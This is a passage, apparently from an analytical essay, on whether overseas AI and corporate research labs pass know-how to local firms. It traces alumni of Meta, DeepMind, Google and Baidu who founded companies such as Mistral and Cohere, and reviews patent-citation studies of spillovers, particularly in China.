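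Anyone could have read the Chinchilla and LLaMA papers, and other researchers had published the two techniques that Mistral 7B used to reduce the cost of running it. Outsiders lacked practice in making all of this work together in a large training run. LLaMA's acknowledgements give some idea of how much that involved, thanking colleagues for help with training stability, removing duplicate text and computing infrastructure. None of those colleagues is an author of *Mistral 7B*. Mistral's team had either learned enough by working beside them or found others who could do the same jobs. Mistral had a leading small model six months after its founding, which is strong evidence that the founders brought usable know-how, though it doesn't show how much of their skill came from the labs.

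The labs' names also helped founders raise money. Mistral raised €105 million in June 2023, before it had released anything, when investors had little to judge it by except its founders' backgrounds. Lightspeed, the lead investor, opened its announcement, *Building With Mistral* (2023), by saying that "key members of Meta's and Alphabet's AI research teams" had founded the company.

The auction model of Fosfuri and colleagues helps explain why Meta didn't stop them. Meta earned its money from advertising and shared LLaMA with researchers for free, so a startup that sold language models threatened little of its income. Pay was also not the only consideration for people leaving large companies. The founder of FlexAI, another Paris startup, said in Sifted's *‘There’s a war for the top 1%’* (2024) that its recruits were "tired of being subordinate to the US". He had also seen a large technology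 company offer a candidate three times the startup's salary.

Former lab staff started Mistral, but the company soon hired more widely. Sifted examined 50 researchers and engineers who had joined in the previous year and found that eight had come directly from Meta, six from Google or DeepMind, and the other 36 from elsewhere.

### Mistral in 2026 and the newer Paris companies

Mistral is still much smaller than its American competitors. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion at a valuation of about €21 billion, when Anthropic's valuation was nearly 40 times higher (Landauro and Howcroft, *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*). *Qu'est-il advenu de la startup française Mistral AI ?* says that Mistral lost ground to American and Chinese companies because it lacked computing power and money. Mistral will spend much of the new funding on computing, according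 to Deutscher (2026), *Open-source AI developer Mistral closes €3B funding round*.

Being European has helped Mistral find customers, who can run its models on their own servers. In June the United States limited foreign access to two advanced Anthropic models, which gave European companies a reason to want a local supplier. Mistral expects to be earning at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of 2026. It has also attracted public money. The French state bank Bpifrance joined its 2025 funding round, and an EU-backed fund helped lead the latest one. In October Mistral launched a new model, ML4, which Euronews' *What to know about Mistral's new model* (2026) describes as a bet on European sovereignty.

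Other Paris companies have similar origins, though some owe less to the Paris labs than they seem to:

- **Kyutai** has the closest connection to Facebook's Paris lab, where three of its six founders worked. It publishes its research openly, so companies that hire none of its staff can benefit from it.
- **H Company**, which builds AI agents, raised $220 million in its first funding round. Its original team included four former DeepMind researchers. One of them, Laurent Sifre, had been a lead author of the Chinchilla study with Mensch.
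- **Bioptimus** applies AI to biology. Three of its founders were Google scientists, and it began with $35 million.
- **Nabla**, founded in 2018, makes software that reduces doctors' paperwork. Asterès credits it to a former manager at Facebook's Paris lab, but Sifted says that its co-founder Alexandre LeBrun spent four years at the company's lab in California. If so, he brought know-how back from the home country.

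LeBrun now runs Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), which LeCun started after leaving Meta at the end of 2025. AMI is developing "world models", systems meant to predict how the physical world behaves. In March 2026 it raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). It then had about a dozen employees in Paris, New York, Singapore and Montreal. LeCun told a Paris conference that Silicon Valley was "completely hypnotised by generative models" and that this research had to happen elsewhere, Sifted reports. He was already a famous scientist when Facebook hired him, and he led its research from the United States, so AMI is poor evidence of what people learned at the Paris lab. Still, he might have been less likely to base a company in Paris without the researchers the lab had gathered.

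Many French AI founders never worked for a foreign company's lab. *French AI Mafia*, a ranking by the recruiter The Big Search of the employers that produced the most founders, puts Google, Meta and IBM in the top ten, but most of the others it lists are established French organisations, such as banks, consulting firms and defence companies. Mistral's founders trained at the École Polytechnique and the École Normale Supérieure, two of France's most selective institutions. That sort of education had attracted Facebook to Paris.

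### London and Toronto

In London the startup came before the overseas lab. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg met at University College London's Gatsby Unit, which studies both brains and machine learning, and founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman in 2010. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and funded a far larger research programme than a startup could have afforded. The lab grew to hundreds of staff at its headquarters and opened five offices elsewhere, according to Heston and Zwetsloot.

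David Silver's career shows how hard it is to separate what researchers learn at a lab from what they bring to it. Silver wrote a doctorate on computer Go in Canada and joined DeepMind before Google bought it. His team used Google's money and specialised chips to build AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Silver's new London company, Ineffable Intelligence, also relies on reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind AlphaGo. He brought much of the idea to DeepMind, but he must also have learned a lot from years of running very large experiments at Google's expense.

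DeepMind's alumni have also built companies in other countries. Suleyman co-founded Inflection AI in California and then moved to Microsoft. Some of DeepMind's knowledge of language models reached Mistral through DeepMind's Paris office. Mistral is a French competitor of both DeepMind and the British startups around it.

Toronto already had an even stronger research base when Google arrived. Geoffrey Hinton had taught at the University of Toronto since 1987, and in 2012 he and two students built AlexNet, the image recognition network that led much of the field to adopt deep learning. Google bought their tiny company the next year and later built a research group in the city around Hinton.

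Nick Frosst worked in that group, and in 2019 he founded Cohere in Toronto with Aidan Gomez and Ivan Zhang. Cohere sells language models to businesses, competing with Google. Gomez brought the most relevant experience. As an undergraduate at the University of Toronto, he interned at Google in California and co-wrote *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. He gained that experience at the company's home lab, not its Toronto office.

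Cohere, a Canadian company, later hired Joelle Pineau, now its AI director (AFP, *France and Europe*, 2025). Pineau had set up Facebook's Montreal lab in 2017 and gone on to lead Meta's AI research lab, one of the largest in the world. She was already a professor at McGill University when Facebook hired her.

Foreign labs can also absorb local companies. Heston and Zwetsloot note that Microsoft based its expansion in Montreal on Maluuba, a Canadian startup it had bought. Google did much the same with DeepMind and Hinton's company. In each case, the host country lost an independent company, and that loss has to be weighed against any local company that alumni later founded.

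### Baidu's lab in California

Baidu opened its Silicon Valley AI Lab in Sunnyvale in 2014 and hired Andrew Ng as the company's chief scientist. Ng was a Stanford professor who had helped start Google's deep learning group. The lab concentrated on speech recognition. Most systems at the time used a chain of separate parts, and experts tuned each part by hand. One part recognised the basic sounds of a language, and another matched them to words in a pronunciation dictionary. The lab's system, Deep Speech, replaced most of the chain with one neural network that learned to turn sound directly into letters.

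This made the system easier to improve, since the team could often give the network more recordings instead of redesigning a part. In *Deep Speech 2*, Dario Amodei and colleagues (2015) trained nearly the same network on English and Mandarin. On one English test, the English version got about 14 percent of words wrong after training on 1,200 hours of speech and about 8.5 percent after 12,000 hours. In general, ten times as much data cut the error rate by about 40 percent.

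Two years later the lab published a broader study of this pattern, *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, by Hestness and colleagues (2017). They examined translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech. For each task they trained networks on larger and larger portions of the data, and searched for the model size that worked best on each portion. Over a wide range, the error followed a power law:

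*error ≈ a × m^(−b)*

Here *m* is the amount of training data, *a* depends on the task and the model, and *b* sets how fast the error falls. Across the tasks, *b* ranged from about 0.07 to 0.35. If *b* is 0.3, ten times as much data halves the error. If it is 0.07, the same increase cuts the error by only 15 percent. Better model designs lowered the error but barely changed *b*. The best model size also grew predictably, though more slowly than the data.

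A team can train several small models, draw the curve and estimate what a much more expensive run will achieve before paying for it. Amodei had left Baidu by the time the study appeared, but he has said in interviews that he first noticed the effect of scale while working on speech there. He went to Google and then to OpenAI, where he co-wrote *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan and colleagues, 2020), which measured similar curves for language models and helped to justify training much larger ones. The Chinchilla study, which Mensch worked on, later corrected that paper's advice on model size.

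Amodei, whose first job in AI was at Baidu, co-founded Anthropic in 2021 and now heads it. The American company is one of the leading AI developers, and since 2025 it has refused to sell its models to Chinese-owned companies. Amodei had trained as a biophysicist, so Baidu's lab probably taught him a good deal. But he spent only about a year there, and he might otherwise have noticed the effect of scale at Google.

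Ng is a much weaker example of training because he was already well known when he joined. Ng (2026) recalls in *Jensen Huang's Nvidia legacy, Claude Fable 5.2 and Anthropic's IPO* that Nvidia had supported his early work with graphics chips at Stanford and Google. After leaving Baidu in 2017, he started DeepLearning.AI, an online teaching company, and a fund that creates AI startups. Sharan Narang, who co-wrote the 2017 scaling study, is closer to the typical case of an engineer who takes recent experience to another large company. He later co-wrote Meta's Llama 2 paper.

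Baidu seems to have got what it wanted from the lab, American expertise applied to Mandarin as well as English. It also paid for research that American companies later used, through both the published papers and the people who wrote them.

### Why some labs produced rivals

The people who left had often worked on research close to their company's best. Lample and Lacroix had just built Meta's leading language model when they started a language model company. The Baidu researchers who studied scaling were also working at the frontier of the field. Alumni of an office that only adapts finished models would have much less to build on.

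Capital also affected the timing. Facebook's lab had trained researchers for eight years before Mistral appeared. Mistral's founders left their jobs a few months after the release of ChatGPT, when investors were willing to pay for large training runs by a company with no product. Much of that money was American, including Lightspeed's. American funding can draw companies towards the home country of their founders' former employers. Mistral opened an office in Palo Alto in 2024, and Pathway, another French AI company, moved its headquarters from Paris to California, according to Nicoud's *French AI startups journey westward*.

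Rules on changing jobs differ widely between these places. California does not enforce almost any non-compete agreements, which stop employees from joining or starting a competitor for a period after they leave. Ontario banned most new ones in 2021. French employers can use them only if they pay the former employee while the restriction lasts, and English courts enforce them if they are reasonable. Business Insider reported in 2025 that DeepMind was holding some British staff to paid non-competes of up to a year. A year's delay matters because know-how about current models goes out of date so quickly. Still, Mistral and Ineffable Intelligence both started in places that allow non-competes, so these agreements may delay alumni more often than they stop them.

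All four places had strong universities before the lab opened. Companies choose cities for their universities, so it is difficult to tell what a lab would do for a place without them. It is also difficult to generalize from these cases. People write about Paris, London and Toronto because each has a famous startup, but American companies had 42 AI labs abroad in 2019. A fair test would also trace the alumni of labs in cities such as Accra and Bangalore, as Asterès did in Paris, whether or not any of them had founded a company.

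## Do patent records show local firms learning from foreign labs?

Patent records cover thousands of places, most of which never produced a famous startup, so they allow a fairer test than the histories of Paris or Beijing. Some economists count patent citations, which are references in one patent to earlier ones, to see whether local inventors build on a foreign company's work. Others count patents to see whether local firms invent more once a foreign company does research nearby. In most of these studies, local firms gain something, though usually not much. In one, they gained nothing when the foreign company was a leader in its field.

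### How the method works

US patent law requires applicants to cite the earlier inventions that theirs build on, and these citations help set the limits of what the new patent protects. Applicants give up some protection if they cite too many patents, and risk a lawsuit or a penalty if they omit a relevant one. Branstetter (2004), in *Is Foreign Direct Investment a Channel of Knowledge Spillovers?*, contrasts this with academic papers, where a researcher loses almost nothing by citing a friend.

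A simple count of citations would still be misleading. Suppose that 100 later patents cite a Boston company's patent, and ten of them come from Boston. Boston's inventors may be learning from their neighbours, or the city may just have a lot of people working in that field. Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson (1993), in *Geographic Localization of Knowledge Spillovers as Evidenced by Patent Citations*, found a way to separate the two explanations:

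1. Take a patent and find the later patents that cite it, leaving out any that belong to the same owner.
2. For each citing patent, find a control patent from the same technology class and about the same date that does not cite the original.
3. Compare how many of the citing patents and how many of the controls come from the same place as the original.

Suppose ten of 100 patents that cite a Boston patent also come from Boston, compared with four of 100 control patents from the same field. The field's concentration in Boston then explains about four of the ten local citations, and the other six suggest local learning. Jaffe and colleagues found that citing patents were more local than the controls, especially within a single metropolitan area, and that the difference faded very slowly. If knowledge tends to stay near the people who produced it, a company that opens a lab abroad may bring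 some of its knowledge within reach of local firms.

Economists usually test whether local firms learn from a foreign lab by comparing citations to matched patents. They take a patent from a company's headquarters and find a similar one from the same country and year whose owner has no lab in the host country. They then compare the share of each patent's citations that comes from host-country firms. If Chinese firms account for a larger share of the citations to Microsoft's patents than to the matched ones, Microsoft's Beijing lab may have helped them learn about the company's work.

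The result depends on how similar the controls are. The US system had about 430 patent classes but more than 100,000 subclasses, so two patents in one class can describe quite different technologies. Thompson and Fox-Kean argued that the 1993 study overestimated how local learning is within the United States, though they confirmed that national borders slow learning. *Knowledge spillovers and patent citations* therefore uses several measures of similarity to choose the controls when it repeats the 1993 comparison on US patents from 1976 to 2015.

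### Citations that reflect no learning

Inventors do not choose all of the citations in their patents. According to Guangwei Li's *The Role of R&D Offshoring in Knowledge Diffusion*, patent office examiners added about 31 percent of the citations in US patents granted from 2001 to 2012. Lawyers add others, and inventors add some after finishing the work. Li also describes a survey of inventors about their patents' citations, which Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Fogarty published in 2000. About half of the answers indicated that no knowledge had passed from the earlier invention to the later one, a quarter that some clearly had, and the rest that some possibly had.

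The patent office has labelled examiners' citations since 2001, so researchers can now remove them. This only partly solves the problem. Even if all 31 examiner citations in every 100 belong to the half that reflect no learning, 19 of the remaining 69, more than a quarter, would still reflect none.

Random errors of this kind matter less in a comparison of thousands of patents, because they affect the controls too. A more serious problem is that examiners and lawyers add citations when two inventions are similar. If Chinese firms move into Microsoft's fields for their own reasons, citations to Microsoft will rise whether or not anyone has learned from it.

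Citations also miss a lot of learning. A firm that copies a product without inventing anything new does not cite anyone, and neither does a firm that keeps its methods secret. But a citation can be a sign that someone gained tacit knowledge in person, even though a patent document cannot contain that knowledge. *Asymmetry of knowledge spillovers between MNCs and host country firms* (Singh, 2007) gives the example of a student who cites a supervisor's paper but learned most of its content by working with the supervisor.

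### Do host-country firms cite the company more?

Branstetter followed 189 Japanese companies from 1980 to 1997 and counted their subsidiaries in the United States. Each additional factory or distribution centre a company built there was associated with roughly 2 to 3 percent more citations of its patents by American inventors. The effect of research labs was less than half as large when Branstetter measured both together. A likely reason is that Japanese companies used their best production methods in the new factories, but opened many of the labs to learn from Americans. AI companies also open labs mainly for their own benefit, to gain talented staff, but they can't use those staff well without teaching them how the company works.

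Singh examined 30 host countries and found that knowledge flowed both ways between foreign companies and local organisations. The foreign companies learned much more than they passed on in technologically advanced countries, but the two flows were nearly equal in less advanced ones.

*Foreign R&D satellites as a medium for the international diffusion of knowledge* (Blit, 2017) opens with the example of Microsoft. Patents from the company's headquarters received one citation from patents produced in China in the five years before its Beijing lab opened, and 16 in the next five years. Blit warns that the increase could simply reflect the rapid growth of Chinese innovation or of Microsoft's own patent collection.

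Blit then applied the matching method to 8,013 companies with 14,328 overseas research sites. Firms in the host country accounted for 3.37 percent of the citations to the companies' headquarters patents and 2.95 percent of those to the controls. The first share is 14 percent higher, but the difference is about four citations in every thousand. Blit counted a site in any overseas country where a company had at least one patent by local inventors, and more than half of the sites had only one such patent. The effect was larger for sites with more patents.

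Companies might also choose countries where firms already follow their work closely. Blit therefore compared citations before and after each site's first patent. The host country's share of citations was higher afterwards, relative to the controls, but some of the rise came in the year before that patent, which weakens the claim that the site caused it. Blit thinks the sites had probably been open for some time by then, because research takes years to produce a patent, but cannot rule out an earlier trend. When Blit repeated the test with false opening dates and false host countries, the effect disappeared.

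The most recent large study, *Knowledge Diffusion Through FDI* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2024), covers foreign investment of every kind, not only labs. It tracked 12,656 companies and 60 countries from 2003 to 2022. Five years after a company first bought a firm in a country, patents from that country cited the investing company about 7.8 percent more than they otherwise would have. When the company built a new operation instead, the increase was 10.6 percent. Both increases are from a very low base, since a typical investor had received only about one citation from the country before investing there.

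According to these studies, a host country needs some ability of its own to benefit. Ahn and colleagues found much larger effects in countries that already held many patents, and no clear effect where the host country's technologies differed from the investor's. Blit found that learning increased with a country's strength in a technology and declined only at the very top, where local firms had little left to learn. On this evidence, Beijing should have gained more from an AI lab than a city with few computer scientists. But Li found that local organisations in China cited foreign companies less after those companies opened labs there, the opposite of the usual result.

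### Following the inventors

An increase in citations does not show how the knowledge travelled. *Recruiting for Ideas* (Singh and Agrawal, 2011) examined one route, the hiring of inventors from other employers. It compared how often the new employer cited the recruits' earlier patents before and after hiring them, using similar patents as controls. These citations more than tripled. But almost half of the increase came from the recruits building on their own ideas, and the recruits' importance declined surprisingly slowly.

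So a firm that hires a lab's alumni may not spread their knowledge widely among its other staff, and could lose much of it if they leave. This only partly reassures critics of overseas labs, because a company that hires someone to lead the training of its models benefits from that person's judgement even if nobody else there acquires it.

Blit also found that host-country firms learned more from labs that employed many inventors who had previously patented for other local firms, presumably because those inventors had more local contacts and were more likely to move back. Host-country firms also learned more from labs with many inventors from headquarters, who knew more of the company's work, and less from labs with many long-serving inventors. These are correlations, and a lab that works hard to keep its staff might also be more careful with its secrets.

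Blit found that inventors who had previously patented for other companies abroad made no clear difference to how far the headquarters' knowledge spread. Many of MSRA's senior scientists had careers of this kind. But they also brought skills from their earlier employers, which Blit's measure would miss because those skills would not appear as citations to Microsoft.

### Do local firms invent more?

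Crescenzi, Dyèvre and Neffke (2020), in *Innovation catalysts*, counted patents instead of citations, because a region's inventors could cite a foreign company more often without becoming more inventive. They used US patents, because companies everywhere want protection in the American market, but studied only inventors who lived outside the United States. They divided the world into 1,549 regions and inventions into 37 technologies, and treated each combination, such as communications technology in Bavaria, as a separate case.

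Crescenzi and colleagues studied the first time inventors in a region patented something in a given technology for a foreign company. They included only companies from OECD countries, a group of mostly rich economies, and first patents from 1985 to 2007. A first patent is a reasonable sign of local research, though it does not necessarily mean the company opened a lab. Local people made up 93 percent of the inventors on these patents. Of the patents whose current owner they could trace, 61 percent had an owner with a subsidiary in the region.

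Foreign companies tend to choose richer and better-educated regions, which might have become more inventive anyway. Crescenzi and colleagues therefore estimated how likely each region was to attract foreign research, based on its population, schooling and income over several years. They matched each region that had attracted foreign research with up to five control regions that were about as likely to attract it but had not. The controls had to be in another country and were matched for the same technology and year. This gave them 3,134 region-technology pairs with foreign research and 7,369 controls.

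They then used difference-in-differences to compare how patenting changed in the two groups, which had followed similar paths before the foreign company's first patent. Five years after that patent, patenting was about 16 percent higher than expected from the control group, excluding the foreign company's own patents. Domestic firms accounted for about 7 percentage points of this increase, and other foreign companies that arrived later accounted for the remaining 9.

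Crescenzi and colleagues calculate that the average region rose 14 places on a scale of 100 in the world ranking of patenting. Many regions had very few patents, so a few extra ones could move them a long way up, which makes the rise sound more impressive than the 16 percent. More than half of the total gain came from attracting other foreign companies, whose research may create good jobs but doesn't show that local firms have learned anything.

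The gains were larger in East Asia, where total patenting rose by 23 percent and patenting by domestic firms by 13 percent. In Europe and Central Asia the figures were 11 and 4 percent. Gains were also large in computing, electrical technology and medical technology. Both patterns suggest that the worldwide average understates how much a computing lab in China or Taiwan might help local firms.

The matching has two weaknesses. Some unmeasured change, such as a new government policy, could have attracted foreign companies and encouraged local inventors at the same time. The study also dropped 2,597 of the 5,731 pairs that had attracted foreign research, because no control was similar enough. The dropped pairs may include the strongest research centres, where AI companies most like to open labs.

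### Why technology leaders passed on less

Crescenzi and colleagues then separated technology leaders, which they defined as the 5 percent of companies with the most patents in their field, from the rest. When the foreign company was a leader, the total gain was only about half as large, and domestic firms gained nothing, although we might expect them to learn the most from leaders. When the foreign company was in the bottom 80 percent, patenting by domestic firms rose by about 9 percent.

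Their explanation is that leaders have the most to lose from sharing knowledge and the least to gain. A weaker company may tolerate losing some know-how because it learns from local firms in return. The patent records offer several pieces of evidence for this:

- **Alliances.** Leaders were less likely to share ownership of a patent with a domestic firm. The gap was about half the average rate, though such alliances were rare for everyone.
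- **Staff.** About 9 percent of inventors moved from a foreign company to a domestic firm, but the rate for leaders was 1.6 percentage points lower. Leaders also hired fewer inventors from domestic firms and brought more from headquarters.
- **Citations.** Local patents cited the leaders' patents twice as often as control patents did. For lower-ranking companies, they did so five times as often.

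The staff figures fit the auction model, in which a company can outbid a local firm to keep a worker whose departure would be costly. But the difference in departures is too small to explain much by itself. If leaders lost inventors to domestic firms only about a fifth less often than average, and those inventors were the main source of learning, domestic firms should still have gained something.

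Location may explain more of the result. Leaders tended to choose regions with lower incomes, less schooling and fewer patents than the regions other companies chose, perhaps to avoid capable competitors, though their regions had just as many public research institutes. Local firms there may have had too little absorptive capacity to learn from anyone. Crescenzi and colleagues allowed for differences in income and schooling when they compared companies, but the same leaders might still have passed on much more knowledge in a stronger region. They acknowledge that weak local firms could also explain the low numbers of alliances and staff moves.

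Foreign ownership itself may send some of the benefits abroad. Matusik studied 35 emerging economies from 1995 to 2014 and found that later learning from an invention was more likely to stay in the country if the invention had a local owner.

### Do leading AI companies fit this pattern?

Crescenzi and colleagues ranked companies by patents filed between 1975 and 1985, so the leaders in their study were mostly companies of an earlier era. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic did not exist then, and Microsoft was a young software company. They also counted only the first foreign company to patent in each region and technology. Microsoft's Beijing lab would not count if another foreign company had already patented computing research there.

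A better question is whether today's AI companies behave as those leaders did. MSRA and Facebook's Paris lab mostly did not, since both opened near strong universities, trained many students and published much of their research. If leaders pass on little because they keep to themselves, these two labs should have passed on more, and their alumni's careers suggest that they did.

OpenAI and Anthropic only partly fit the theory. They reveal little about how they train their best models and can afford to outbid almost any local firm for staff, as the theory predicts for leaders. But they have put research teams in London and Zurich, close to competitors who could make good use of their know-how, which leaders trying to avoid such competitors would not have done. They probably care more about hiring the researchers in those cities than about the risk of losing a few.

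Patents are also a poor record of AI research, since companies publish much of it and keep much of the rest secret. Mistral's founders could use what they had learned at DeepMind and Meta without citing a patent, and Dario Amodei could do the same with what he had learned at Baidu's lab in California. A study of patents could therefore miss any transfer from these labs.

Patent citations can also overstate learning. A large company may patent a minor improvement to a phone's camera software and cite several Microsoft patents because its lawyers are thorough. Those citations would count as learning from Microsoft even if none of the company's engineers had read the patents or met anyone from the lab.

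### Citations of AI papers

Researchers could apply much the same method to citations of papers instead of patents. They could match a paper from an overseas lab with one on the same topic, published in the same month by a company with no lab in the host country, and compare how often local firms cite each. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for the overseas labs of AI companies.

Results based on paper citations would be difficult to interpret. Anyone can read an AI paper on the day it goes online, so a citation is weak evidence that the reader had any contact with the lab. Chinese companies cited MSRA's ResNet paper, but so did people all over the world who had never met its authors. Citations are also easy to add, and researchers often cite famous work out of habit.

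A comparison would be more informative if it left out famous papers. Suppose Chinese firms cited a little-known MSRA paper on data cleaning far more often than a similar paper from a California lab. Personal contact would be a plausible explanation, especially if the firms that cited the MSRA paper most had hired the lab's former interns. But the firms might also have found the paper because it dealt with Chinese text, so the California paper would have to deal with Chinese text too.

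Even a careful study of this kind would lose track of alumni who joined companies that publish little. The ResNet authors who joined Megvii kept publishing, but an engineer who fixes a failing training run at a secretive startup leaves no paper to cite.

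## Why do some studies of China find less learning than expected?

Guangwei Li found that Chinese organisations cited foreign companies' patents less than expected after those companies began research in China. Economists who measured productivity or patent sales, rather than citations, found that China had learned a great deal from multinationals. These findings can both be true, because a local firm can learn from a company without citing its patents.

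### Citations after the research began

Li counted a multinational as doing research in China if, by the end of 2012, it had at least ten US patents with an inventor living there. That gave 123 companies. The threshold excludes a company whose only link to China is, for example, a postdoctoral researcher who worked on an invention in America and then returned to China.

Li then matched patents that these companies had produced outside China with control patents from organisations that had no inventors in China. The two patents in each pair had to share a narrow technology subclass and the inventors' country, and their application dates had to be within a year of each other. Only 38 percent of the companies' patents had a match that close. Li left out citations added by patent examiners, and counted Chinese universities and research institutes as well as firms.

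After the companies had begun research in China, Chinese organisations made 0.076 percent of all citations to their patents, a share 14 percent lower than the 0.088 percent for the control patents. But inventors worldwide cited the companies' patents more often than the controls, so both groups received almost the same number of Chinese citations, roughly 960 each. The lower share shows only that Chinese organisations cited the companies' patents less than the patents' general popularity would lead us to expect.

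Companies that go to China may also differ from others in ways that affect citations, such as being better at protecting their inventions. Li therefore used difference-in-differences on a smaller group of at most 42 companies whose first patent from China dated from 2004 to 2007. Li assumed research had begun a year before that patent and, from 2001 to 2010, tracked citations to 10,708 older patents and the same number of controls. The table gives the Chinese share of citations and the approximate number of Chinese citations each share implies.

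| | Before research in China | After research in China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies' patents | 0.055% (28 citations) | 0.078% (41 citations) |
| Control patents | 0.047% (22 citations) | 0.158% (77 citations) |

The Chinese share more than tripled for the controls but rose by less than 50% for the companies. "Fewer citations" therefore means fewer than expected from the controls, not fewer than before.

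Li's preferred estimate, which compares each patent with itself over time, is that research in China reduced the Chinese share of citations by 46 percent. A simpler regression gives 58 percent. Both effects are large, but they rest on only about 168 Chinese citations in total. Given its standard error, the preferred estimate is compatible with a reduction of about 6 to 86 percent.

The timing gives the result some support. Li found no downward trend in the years before research began, and the estimates for all seven later periods are negative, although only three are statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The choice of starting date is less convincing. Li chose a year before the first Chinese patent partly because citations had already begun to fall by then, and moving the date back another year leaves the result just short of significance at the same level.

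The group also excludes many companies that do serious research in China, because they started too early. Microsoft, which has done research in Beijing since 1998, is almost certainly one of them.

### Were Chinese applicants hiding their sources?

Chinese firms might have kept using the companies' inventions but stopped citing them to avoid attention. Li tested this with the citations that patent examiners add. Examiners are supposed to find relevant patents that applicants have missed or concealed, so widespread concealment should have led to more examiner citations of the companies' patents, but Li found no clear increase.

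Chinese inventors' patents and the companies' patents became more similar over the period, so the inventors probably didn't cite the companies less because they had moved into technologies where the companies' patents were less relevant. If they had, examiners would also have cited the companies less, and Li found no clear decrease in examiners' citations.

The examiner test is too imprecise to rule out either explanation. Its main estimate is consistent with both a fall of about a third and a rise of about 60 percent. The test also casts doubt on Li's own explanation that Chinese firms deliberately avoided building on the companies' work. If they had avoided it on a large scale, examiners should have found fewer of the companies' patents relevant.

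Know-how clearly reached the companies' own staff in China, who cited the companies' foreign patents about twice as often as the control patents. It is less clear whether it spread beyond them. Chinese organisations made 0.274 percent of the citations to patents the companies produced in China, and 0.172 percent of those to similar patents from the same companies' other sites. Li interprets the difference as little evidence of learning because it could be due to chance. But the comparison rests on only about 20 Chinese citations in the first group and ten in the second, so it is equally poor evidence that nobody learned.

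### A lab three blocks away

In August 2016, Li interviewed managers, engineers and patent specialists at eleven organisations in five Chinese cities: seven large Chinese companies, two foreign research centres, a venture capital firm and a joint venture's factory. Almost everyone at the Chinese companies agreed that foreign research had given them more to learn from, but several also described a drawback of using it.

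The clearest example came from the venture capital firm, which had advised a startup on patents. The startup's engineers had built an existing machine learning algorithm into their product, then discovered that a large American software company had patented part of it. After several rounds of discussion, the managers decided to replace the algorithm with one of their own. The adviser explained that the American company's lab was "just three blocks away from us" and said, "They know what we are doing." The startup thought its product was promising and did not want to give the American company a reason to attack it in China or the United States.

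Li argues that a nearby lab makes it easier for a multinational to watch local rivals and retaliate if they use its inventions. A researcher at one foreign lab often talked to a former classmate who ran an important project at a Chinese rival. A scientist recalled in an interview that colleagues in sales sometimes brought in Chinese competitors' products for the lab to examine. A manager at a Chinese manufacturer said his company had freely used a foreign firm's technology when that firm had only salesmen in China, but had to be very careful once the foreign firm employed engineers there.

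Foreign companies can retaliate without suing. When one Chinese company built on a device that its American supplier had patented, the supplier doubled the price of another product that the Chinese company could not buy elsewhere. Interviewees also mentioned foreign companies' good relations with the Chinese government and their influence over local partners.

Li looked for the same pattern in records of business alliances from 1998 to 2008, comparing 20 multinationals that did research in China with 138 that did not. Overall, companies with better connections in China received more Chinese citations, as we'd expect if partners pass on knowledge. But among the companies that did research there, the better-connected ones did not receive more. Li calls this result suggestive, which seems right given that only 20 companies were in that group.

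The interviews show that some firms worry about retaliation, but eleven organisations are too few to show how common the worry is. Only the startup story describes a firm giving up a technology because a lab was nearby, and it comes from an adviser rather than the startup's own engineers. The two classmates could also pass know-how to each other through their friendship.

Even if deterrence is common, it may not prevent the transfer that critics of overseas labs fear. The startup stopped using a patented algorithm, but its engineers wrote another. Li points out that this kind of pressure could push Chinese firms to invent more original technology and eventually make them stronger competitors. A former intern who has learned how to fix a failing training run can also use that skill without infringing any patent.

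The data are also old. Li stopped at 2012 because the Chinese government then began to promote "independent innovation" with new incentives, which would have made the effect of foreign research harder to isolate. In the patents Li examined, Chinese organisations accounted for only 13,228 of about 19 million citations. Companies the size of Alibaba or ByteDance probably have less to fear from an angry supplier than firms did then.

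### Research that is worth little on its own

A company can also limit what local firms learn by choosing which work to give the lab. Zhao (2006), in *Conducting R&D in Countries With Weak Intellectual Property Rights Protection*, asks why multinationals did research in countries such as China and India, where the law gave inventors little protection from copying. Skilled researchers were cheap there, partly because local firms earned too little from inventions to make full use of the researchers' skills. Zhao argues that a multinational can hire these researchers safely if their work is useful only when combined with knowledge the company keeps elsewhere.

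An early draft of the study, from 2003, expresses this as a ratio. If a company has two technologies, *a₁* and *a₂*, and *V* is the value of whatever stands in the brackets, then

*δ = [V(a₁) + V(a₂)] / V(a₁ + a₂)*

Suppose each technology is worth 10 by itself but the two are worth 100 together, so that *δ* is 0.2. The company can develop *a₁* in Beijing and keep *a₂* in California. A rival who copies *a₁* gets something worth 10 but can't compete for the combined value of 100. If each technology were worth 45 by itself, *δ* would be 0.9, and the company would lose far more from the same leak.

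Zhao developed the idea after interviews at multinational research labs in Beijing and Shanghai in 2002. Researchers there were not very worried about theft. Some thought outsiders lacked the ability to copy their work, and others thought outsiders had no reason to. For example, Microsoft's Beijing lab developed AutoMovie, which edited home videos automatically, and Microsoft built it into Movie Maker, which came with Windows. A rival could have copied the algorithm but could not have included it in Windows. Companies also watched a project more closely, or moved it out of China, as it approached the market.

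Zhao then examined patents from 1,567 American companies. These companies made more internal use of technologies developed in countries with weak protection than of technologies from other foreign sites. Companies that did research in such countries also had closer links between their technologies overall. The second finding may help explain Li's result, because an invention that depends on the rest of a company's technology gives outsiders less to build on, wherever the company developed it. But these are correlations, and large companies with closely linked products may be more likely to open labs in China.

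This strategy protects a company's products much better than its researchers' skills. A video researcher who left Microsoft could not take Windows along, but could use the same knowledge at any company with its own users. Few Chinese companies could offer that in 2002. Once ByteDance had a popular video app, such a researcher was worth much more to it, and Microsoft's control of Windows no longer offered much protection.

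### Joint ventures and the 30 percent estimate

The largest estimates of what China has learned come from studies of foreign investment in general. For years, China limited foreign ownership in some industries, so many companies could enter only through a joint venture with a local partner. Economists call this policy "quid pro quo" because foreign companies gave up technology in return for market access.

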